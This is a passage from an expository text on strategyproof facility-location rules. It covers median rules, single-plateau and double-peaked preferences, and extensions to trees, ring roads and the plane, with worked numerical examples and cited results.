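The rule is truthful against all three kinds of lie, because any list she sends counts only as a vote for 0 or for 10. But her median alone doesn't always determine her vote. If all her locations are between 0 and 10, her loss at 0 is their sum and her loss at 10 is the sum of their distances from 10, so she prefers 0 exactly when their mean is below 5.

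Wang and colleagues use a vote of this kind for a facility that everybody wants to be far from. On a street from 0 to 1, each agent votes for the end with the larger total distance from her locations, or for 0 if the totals are equal. This rule is sensible because every agent's favourite position is one of the ends. They show that no deterministic truthful rule has a better guarantee for the agents' total satisfaction.

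### Why efficiency leaves only medians

The vote between 0 and 10 is wasteful for a library that people want nearby, because the library goes to 0 or 10 even if everybody's median is 5. A more careful rule might hold a vote only for some reports, so we need a general argument to show that an efficient rule can never use a vote.

Assume that every agent has a single best point. With only two agents, an efficient rule cannot let an agent with peak $y$ get $s$, to the left of $y$, with one list and $h$, to the right, with another. If the other agent's peak is at or to the right of $y$, both agents prefer $y$ to $s$, so $s$ is inefficient. If it is to the left of $y$, both prefer $y$ to $h$, so $h$ is inefficient.

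With more agents, some may have peaks to the left of $s$ and others to the right of $h$, so both outcomes can be efficient. Yan and Chen handle this case with a long induction that uses anonymity, but a shorter argument works without anonymity. Some list $P$ with peak $y$ strictly favours $s$ or $h$. Suppose it favours $s$; the other case is the mirror image. By the lemma, $P$ leads to $s$. Let $Q$ be a list with peak $y$ that leads to $h$. Now replace the lists of the other agents whose peaks are to the left of $y$ by $P$, one at a time, starting with the leftmost.

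1. *If our agent reports $Q$, the library stays at $h$.* Suppose replacing the list of an agent with peak $p$ moved the library from $h$ to $x$. If $x$ were at $p$ or between $p$ and $h$, she would have gained by sending $P$ under her old preference. If $x$ were to the right of $h$, she would now gain by sending her old list. If $x$ were to the left of $p$, everyone would prefer $p$, because no peak is now to the left of it. So $x = h$.
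2. *If our agent reports $P$, the library starts at $s$ and ends at $h$.* After the last replacement, no peak is to the left of $y$, so an efficient rule cannot build there. By the lemma, the only other possibility is $h$.
3. *Somebody therefore gains by lying.* Consider the first replacement that moves the library to $h$. Until then, it was always to the left of $y$, and each replacement left it where it was or moved it closer to $y$. If it had moved further away, the replaced agent, who now has list $P$, would have gained by sending her old list. Just before the jump, the library was therefore at $s$ or between $s$ and $y$, and an agent with list $P$ strictly prefers that position to $h$. The agent whose replacement caused the jump has list $P$, so she gains by sending her old list.

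This contradicts truthfulness, so only an agent's peak can affect the outcome, and Moulin's theorem for efficient rules applies. For agents with single best points $p_1, \dots, p_n$, a rule is anonymous, Pareto efficient and truthful against false values, hiding and repetition if and only if there are $n-1$ phantoms such that it always returns

$$\operatorname{med}\{p_1, \dots, p_n, b_1, \dots, b_{n-1}\}.$$

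Yan and Chen's other main theorem gives the same family of rules when the only lies agents can tell are false values, provided that they all have the same number of locations. They find this somewhat surprising, because a planner with fewer lies to prevent might be expected to have more rules to choose from. She doesn't, because every lie in the proof above replaces one list with another, and if all lists have the same length, these lies are false values.

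If agents have different numbers of locations and can misreport them but not hide or repeat them, the planner has more choices. She can use the median of the agents' medians, weighting each by the agent's number of locations, or build at the median of whoever has the most locations, taking the leftmost such median if several agents tie. The second rule is anonymous and efficient, and nobody can gain by moving her locations, because that does not change their number. If agents could repeat locations, everyone would send as long a list as possible. Yan and Chen leave open which rules are truthful in this setting.

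### Agents with more than one best point

Yan and Chen also state both theorems for agents with plateaus. They represent an agent with median interval $[y^0, y^1]$ by the point $\beta y^0 + (1-\beta) y^1$, using the same constant $\beta$ for every agent. But neither direction of the theorems holds when agents have true plateaus.

Some rules in the family are inefficient, as the examples with Hal, Iris and Jo showed. There are also suitable rules outside the family, such as the pooled rule, which picks the lower median of all the plateaus' ends. It is truthful against hiding and repetition too, because every agent contributes two ends however long her list is.

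To see that this rule is not in the family, consider two agents, so that there is one phantom $b$.

- If the agents have single locations at 0 and 10, the pooled rule builds at 0, so $b$ must be at or to the left of 0. If we shift both agents by the same distance, the library must still go to the left one. This is true however far we shift them, so $b = -\infty$, and the rule must always choose the smaller of the two representative points.
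- With locations 0, 10 for one agent and 4, 6 for the other, the pooled rule builds at 4. The representative points are $10(1-\beta)$ and $6 - 2\beta$, and the smaller one is 4 only if $\beta = 0.6$.
- With locations 0, 10 and 5, 6, the pooled rule builds at 5. The representative points are $10(1-\beta)$ and $6 - \beta$, and the smaller one is 5 only if $\beta = 0.5$.

No single constant works for both cases. Every agent in this example could have two locations if we list each single location twice, so the pooled rule is also a counterexample to the theorem about false values.

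With plateaus, a rule can use locations outside the median intervals. For example, suppose a rule for two agents builds at the point of their plateaus' overlap nearest to the mean of all reported locations. If the plateaus don't overlap, it builds at the right end of the left plateau. With Hal's houses at 0 and 10 and Jo's at 4 and 6, the mean is 5 and the library goes there. If Hal's houses were at 0, 0, 10 and 40, his median interval would still be 0 to 10, but the mean would be 10 and the library would go to 6.

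The rule is efficient, and neither agent can gain by lying. If the plateaus overlap, the library is at a best point for both agents. If they don't, it is at a best point for the left agent, and the right agent cannot move it to the right of the left agent's plateau, whatever list she sends. The lemma allows such rules because it restricts only outcomes outside an agent's interval. When the outcome is inside, she doesn't care which point the planner chooses, so the planner can use her outer locations to choose it without giving her a reason to lie.

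Yan and Chen's theorems hold when every agent has a single best point, for instance when all agents have the same odd number of locations and can misreport them but not hide or repeat them. Hiding adds a small complication even when everyone has an odd number of locations. An agent with locations 2, 3 and 9 can leave out the 2 and send a list whose median interval is [3, 9], so the planner needs a tie-breaking rule for a list that no honest agent would send.

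## Which preferences and spaces the median argument covers

An agent who lies to a median rule can only leave the library where it is or move it further from her best points, on the same side. The proof of truthfulness therefore requires only that such a move never helps her, whereas the definitions of single-peaked and single-plateau preferences require that it hurts her. So the median should stay truthful for a wider set of preferences.

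### Flat stretches below the top

The agent with a house at 3 walks up to four blocks and takes a bus for anything farther. All positions beyond 7 are equally bad for her, so her preference has a flat stretch at the bottom. If the median is at 8, she can move it to 9 by lying, but she gains nothing, so the median is still truthful.

Instead, the outcome can be inefficient. Suppose she has one neighbour, at 12, and the planner uses a target rule with its target at 8. The library goes to 8, but 12 would be better for the neighbour and no worse for her. Flat stretches at the top can cause the same inefficiency, as they did for Hal, Iris and Jo, but there the planner could avoid it by pooling the ends of the plateaus. Here the planner would also have to ask agents where they stop caring. Flat stretches below the top can also leave a group without a majority winner, as in Fishburn's example with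 three vacant lots.

How far preferences can be loosened therefore depends on what the planner requires of the rule. Berga and Serizawa (2000), in *Maximal domain for strategy-proof rules with one public good*, required truthfulness and a "no vetoer" condition, under which no single agent can block a position that all the others like best. The no-vetoer condition excludes dictatorships, which are truthful for any preferences. They also required the allowed preferences to include a "minimally rich" set of single-peaked ones, in which every position is a possible peak and, for any two positions, one preference with its peak between them favours the first and another favours the second. The largest set that meets these conditions consists of all preferences that are convex in the economist's sense, which allows flat stretches but no dips. The bus rider's preference is convex, so a truthful facility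 rule can allow some preferences that are not single-plateau.

### Why a dip between two good points is too much

A preference that isn't convex has a dip, meaning a position worse than some position on its left and some position on its right. For example, Rita lives at 4 and wants the library exactly two steps away, so her best points are 2 and 6. Her two neighbours want it as close to home as possible. Suppose the planner uses the ordinary median whenever all three agents have single peaks, and looks for a way to include Rita's preference.

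With her neighbours' reports fixed, Rita can get any position between those reports by claiming a single peak at that position. A truthful rule must therefore give her a position she likes at least as much as any in that interval. It also can't give her a position outside the interval, because then someone with a single peak at that position would claim to have Rita's preference to get it.

| Neighbours live at | Rita's available positions | Library |
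|---|---|---|
| 3 and 7 | 3 to 7 | 6 |
| 1 and 5 | 1 to 5 | 2 |
| 1 and 7 | 1 to 7 | 2 or 6 |

In the last row the planner can choose 2 or 6, and either choice gives one of Rita's neighbours a reason to lie. If she chooses 2, the neighbour at 3 in the first row can report 1, which moves the library from 6 to 2 and cuts his distance from 3 to 1. If she chooses 6, the neighbour at 5 in the second row can report 7, which moves the library from 2 to 6 and also cuts his distance from 3 to 1. A single agent like Rita is therefore enough to make truthfulness impossible.

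The limit is looser if the planner has already settled on a rule that never uses part of the street. With three agents and phantoms at 4, 4, 6 and 6, the library is always between 4 and 6, so the rule stays truthful even if an agent with her best point at 5 prefers 9 to 8. In 1999, Massó and Neme, with Salvador Barberà, asked for which preferences a given median rule stays truthful. *Maximal Domain of Preferences in the Division Problem* (Massó and Neme, 2001) summarises the answer. An agent's preference must have the usual shape on the positions that she leaves open to the rule. Positions beyond those, on the side away from her best points, need only be worse than the nearest open one.

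*Preference Restrictions for Simple and Strategy-Proof Rules* (Neme, Bonifacio and Massó, 2022) starts from a rule and asks which preferences allow it to be truthful, meaning that nobody can gain by lying. It doesn't assume that the options lie on a line. The rule must be anonymous, use only agents' best options, and choose an option whenever everyone likes it best. Such a rule is truthful only if every preference agents may have is "local and weakly single-peaked" relative to partial orders derived from the rule's choices among at most three options. So a planner who wants a simple truthful rule needs agents' preferences to have something like a peak, even if nobody has arranged the options from left to right.

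### Sharing out a fixed amount

The best-known result in favour of single-plateau preferences comes from a different problem. Suppose three gardeners must share exactly 12 hours of work, and each cares only about her own hours. They want to work 2, 3 and 9 hours, a total of 14. The uniform rule, which Yves Sprumont characterised in 1991, sets a common cap so that the hours add up to 12. Here the cap is 7, so the gardeners get 2, 3 and 7 hours. The third gardener can't raise her cap by asking for more, and the other two already have what they want. If the gardeners together want too few hours, the rule sets a common minimum instead.

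Ching and Serizawa (1998), in *A Maximal Domain for the Existence of Strategy-Proof Rules*, showed that the single-plateau preferences are the unique largest set that includes the single-peaked preferences and still allows a truthful, efficient and symmetric rule for this problem. Symmetry means that two agents with the same preference must get equally good shares. Mizobuchi and Serizawa (2005), in *Maximal Domain for Strategy-Proof Rules in Allotment Economies*, reached the same answer starting from a minimally rich set of preferences instead of all the single-peaked ones.

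Both results require one rule to work for every amount. Massó and Neme fixed the amount and found a larger set of preferences, which they call "feebly single-plateaued". They used a stronger form of symmetry, in which agents with the same preference get exactly the same share.

In their example, two agents share 8 units. Both prefer larger shares, except that they are indifferent among shares from 2 to 5. Symmetry gives each of them 4. But if one takes 2 and the other 6, the first is no worse off and the second is better off, so no symmetric rule is efficient. If the agents are instead indifferent among shares from 3 to 6, the equal split is efficient. To do better than 4, an agent would need more than 6, leaving the other with less than 2, which is worse than 4.

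The difference is that 2 + 5 is less than 8 and 3 + 6 is more. A flat stretch below the best shares is harmless if its ends add up to more than the amount, because one agent then can't get a share above the stretch while the other stays on it. If the flat stretch is above the best shares, its ends must add up to less than the amount. Massó and Neme also let an agent who wants more than the equal share rank the shares below the equal share in any order, as long as she prefers none of them to it. Their rule gives her less than the equal share only if the smaller share is just as good to her.

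If the amount can change, every flat stretch below the top makes the equal split inefficient at some amount, so only the single-plateau preferences remain. For example, with 10 units and the flat stretch from 3 to 6, an equal split gives each agent 5, but shares of 3 and 7 would be better for one agent and no worse for the other. Indifference at the top causes no such problem. If both agents like all shares from 2 to 5 best, an equal split of 8 units gives each a best share. An equal split of 12 units gives each 6, and both would like less, but reducing one agent's share would make the other strictly worse off.

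In the division problem, then, the uniform rule would stay truthful if preferences had a flat stretch lower down, but it would again be inefficient, because it would leave some trades unmade that would help one agent without hurting the other.

### Agents with two best points

Rita's preference is realistic enough that several authors have looked for rules that can handle it. Filos-Ratsikas, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Facility location with double-peaked preferences*, suppose that all agents want the facility at the same distance $b$ from home, because a school next door is noisy and a distant one is inconvenient. An agent who lives at $x_i$ has the cost

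$$\text{cost}(y, x_i) = \begin{cases} c + |x_i - b - y| & \text{if } y \le x_i, \\ c + |x_i + b - y| & \text{if } y > x_i, \end{cases}$$

where $c > 0$ is her cost at a best point.

With single peaks, the planner can build at the $k$-th peak from the left, for any fixed $k$. Here almost all such rules fail. Suppose $b = 2$ and the planner builds at the right-hand best point of the leftmost agent. One agent lives at 2, Rita lives at 4 and everybody else lives far to the right. The library goes to 4, Rita's own address. If she reports 0, she becomes the leftmost agent, and the library goes to 2, one of her best points.

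The exceptions are the two outermost points, $b$ to the left of the leftmost home and $b$ to the right of the rightmost one. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove that, with two agents, these are the only truthful rules that are anonymous and move the facility by the same distance if all agents move together. If one agent lives far to the left of $n-1$ others, the first rule makes almost all of them travel the whole distance, and the total cost approaches $n-1$ times the smallest possible. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues also prove that no rule with these two properties is strongly group strategyproof.

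The planner does better by finding the median home and building at one of that agent's two best points, chosen by a fair coin toss. If another agent lies and pushes the median home further away, both possible positions move by the same distance, and whatever she gains at one she loses at the other. The expected total cost is at most $1 + b/c$ times the minimum, or twice the minimum if $b = c$.

### When the planner knows where people live

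Rita's neighbours caused trouble by misreporting their homes. Cole and Jangir (2025), in *Facility Location with Public Locations and Private Doubly-Peaked Costs*, point out that a town usually knows where its residents live, and that what it doesn't know is how close each of them wants the school or fire station to be. In their model, agent $i$ has a public address $x_i$ and a private preferred distance $b_i$. A median-type rule then works without any coin toss:

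1. Find the median of the addresses.
2. Represent each agent at or to the left of it by her right-hand best point, $x_i + b_i$, and each agent to the right of it by her left-hand best point, $x_i - b_i$.
3. Build at the median of these points.

Suppose agents live at 0, 4 and 10 and want the library 1, 2 and 3 steps from home, respectively. The median address is 4, the representative points are 1, 6 and 7, and the library goes at their median, 6. The agents' nearest best points are then 5, 0 and 1 steps from the library, for a total of 6. Placing the library at 4 would make the total 8.

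No agent gains by lying. If an agent lives to the right of the median address, her representative point is at her home or to the left of it, whatever distance she reports. If the library is at her home or to the right of it, she can't move it. If it is to the left, a lie either leaves it where it is or moves it further from her left-hand best point, and can't move it past her home towards her other best point. So each agent can affect the library's location on only one side of her home, where she has a single peak.

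Cole and Jangir add up the distances from the facility to each agent's nearest best point and measure the excess over the smallest possible total. If nobody's preferred distance is more than $B$, the excess is at most $nB$ both for building at the median address and for their rule. They also prove that every deterministic truthful rule has an excess of at least $nB/24$ in some case, even though agents can lie only about their preferred distances.

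### Symmetric preferences and vacant lots

Narrowing the set of preferences keeps every truthful rule and may add new ones. When agents care only about the distance from a single home, the added rules are the median-type rules with jumps that Massó and Moreno de Barreda described. If the planner also wants anonymity and efficiency, narrowing adds no rules, because the range of an efficient rule has no gaps and so the rule cannot jump. Only Moulin's medians with $n-1$ phantoms remain.

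Jumps are useful when the street has only a few vacant lots, such as the two at 1 and 6 in the earlier vote. With three agents and the ordinary median, the library goes to the lot nearer the median home. If the median home is exactly at 3.5, the planner can break the tie by counting the homes on each side, as long as moving a home to the right never moves the library to the left. Massó and Moreno de Barreda list six ways to do this with three agents.

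The result also covers some agents with more than one location. If an agent has two houses and her loss is the sum of her distances, each step away from her plateau adds 2 to her loss on either side, so her preference is symmetric about the midpoint between the houses. The planner can take the median of these midpoints and build at the nearest lot. Agents who care about their largest distance can be represented by the midpoint between their outermost houses, and those who care about squared distances by the mean of their houses. But when the loss is a sum of distances, preferences can be asymmetric with as few as three houses. For an agent with houses at 2, 3 and 9, the median house is closer to lot 1 than to lot 6, but she prefers lot 6.

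The median also works for her if the planner asks each agent for a favourite lot and takes the median of the answers. The truthfulness proof needs only that an agent's favourite lots are neighbours in the list of lots and that she likes the others less the further they are from these. Both hold if she has a single-plateau preference over the whole street. However, the planner may need to know all of an agent's houses to work out her favourite lot, because the median interval is enough only if it contains a lot.

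When only some sites are allowed, building as near as possible to the median may not minimize total distance, even if each agent has one home. *Strategy Proof Mechanisms for Facility Location at Limited Locations* (Walsh, 2020) considers the rule that builds at the feasible site nearest to the median. The resulting total distance can be up to three times the smallest possible. For example, suppose the only lots are at 0 and 10, with eleven agents at 4.9 and ten at 10. The median is 4.9, so the library goes to 0 and the total distance is 153.9. At 10 it would be 56.1.

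No deterministic truthful rule has a better guarantee. Walsh credits this result to Feldman, Fiat and Golomb. To see why it holds, suppose two agents live at 4.9 and 5.1 and the rule builds the library at 0. (If it builds at 10, the argument is the mirror image.) The agent at 5.1 slightly prefers 10, so the library must stay at 0 if she reports 10. Now suppose she really lives at 10. The total distance is 14.9 with the library at 0 and 5.1 with it at 10. As the two original homes move closer to 5, the ratio tends to 3. Walsh proved that the best guarantee for the largest distance also worsens, from 2 to 3.

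### Trees and ring roads

Medians also work on a tree, which is a road network without loops. Suppose three roads meet at a junction. An agent has two shops on the north road, 1 and 4 steps from the junction, one shop 3 steps along the east road and one 3 steps along the west road. From the junction, the distances to her four shops add up to 11. If the library moves north from the junction, it gets closer to two shops and farther from the other two, so the total stays at 11 until the library reaches the first shop. Beyond that shop, the library gets closer to one shop and farther from three, so the total rises. If the library moves east or west from the junction, the total rises immediately.

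If an agent has several locations on a tree and wants to minimize their total distance to the facility, her best points always form a path, which may be a single point. The total distance is constant along a stretch of road only if half of her locations lie in each direction. If three such stretches met at a junction, each of the three roads would have to lead to half of her locations, which is impossible because no location lies on more than one of them.

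The planner can represent each agent by one point of her path and build the library at the median of these points, a position from which no road leads to more than half of them. With an odd number of agents there is exactly one such position, and with an even number the planner can add a phantom point. If the library is not on an agent's path, the whole path, including her representative point, lies along one of the roads leading away from the library. The library could move onto that road only if more points lay there, and hers is already there. A lie can therefore only leave the library where it is or move it down another road, further from her path.

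This argument fails on a loop, because a library that keeps moving away from an agent in one direction eventually approaches her from the other. Take a ring road of length 12, marked like a clock, with agents at 1, 5 and 11. If the planner reads the positions clockwise from 12 and takes the median, the library goes to 5, which is 4 steps from the agent at 1. If that agent reports 11 instead, the median is 11, which is 2 steps from her by the shorter route.

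On such a road, an agent with several locations may not have a plateau either. If she has shops at 12, 4 and 8, her total distance is 8 at each shop and 10 halfway between any two of them, so she has three separate best points. With shops at 12 and 6, her total is 6 everywhere, so she is indifferent among all positions.

According to Serafino and Ventre's *Truthful Mechanisms for the Location of Different Facilities* (2014), James Schummer and Rakesh Vohra's 2002 work on road networks extended Moulin's description of truthful rules to trees and showed that every truthful rule on a circle is dictatorial. The circle result requires that the rule can return every position on the circle. Without this condition, a constant rule and a majority vote between two fixed points are both counterexamples.

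### The plane

In the plane, with straight-line distances, an agent's total distance has a single lowest point unless all her locations lie on one line. If there were two best points, the distance to any location off the line through them would curve upwards along that line, so even one such location would make the midpoint better than either. Erin's shops at 0, 4, 10 and 12 give her a plateau from 4 to 10 because they all stand on the same street. If the shop at 10 were set back one step from the street, the shop at 4 would be her only best point, with a total of about 18.08.

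Even when each agent has a unique best point, the planner can't simply take a median in the plane, because the plane has no natural order. The usual substitute is the coordinate-wise median, which takes the medians of the agents' east–west and north–south positions separately. This rule is truthful if each agent has one home, because a lie can only move each coordinate of the library further from the agent's own, which increases her distance to it.

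The rule no longer minimises the total distance, and the loss depends on which way the axes point. The total can be up to $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ times the smallest possible. If the planner first turns the axes by a random angle, the expected total is at most $4/\pi \approx 1.27$ times the smallest. Song (2026), in *The Exact Approximation Ratio of Uniformly Rotated Coordinate-wise Median*, attributes this second figure to Barak and extends the analysis to planners who give more weight to long distances. Such a planner adds up the $p$-th powers of the distances and takes the $p$-th root, with $p$ between 1 and 2. For an angle $\theta$, let

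$$A(\theta) = \left(|\sin\theta|^p + |\cos\theta|^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

Song proved that the worst-case ratio for randomly turned axes is exactly $2^{1-1/p}$ times the average of $A(\theta)$ over all angles.

Chan, Lin and Wang had already shown that the ratio is at least this large. It rises from $4/\pi$ at $p = 1$ to $\sqrt{2}$ at $p = 2$. Song determines the ratio only for this rule, so another truthful random rule might still do better.

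These guarantees assume that each agent has one home. If an agent has several, the coordinate-wise median may not be truthful. Suppose an agent has houses at (0, 0), (2, 2) and (4, 4), so that only (2, 2) minimizes her total distance to the library. Her neighbours live at (4, 0) and (4, 10). If the planner represents her by (2, 2), the library goes to (4, 2), and her total distance is about 8.47. If she reports all three houses at (2, 3), the library goes to (4, 3), and her total falls to about 8.24. She can't move the library west, but moving it slightly north of her best point brings it closer to the line through her houses.

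The difficulty goes away if people travel along a grid of streets, so that the distance between two points is the east–west distance plus the north–south distance. An agent's loss is then the sum of two losses on a line, one for each direction. She has a median interval in each direction, and her best points form a rectangle, which may be just a segment or a point. With houses at (0, 0) and (4, 4), for example, her total distance is 8 everywhere in the square between them. The planner can run any of the truthful rules for plateaus once for each direction. Neither run uses the reports from the other, so an agent who can't gain by misreporting in either direction can't gain at all.
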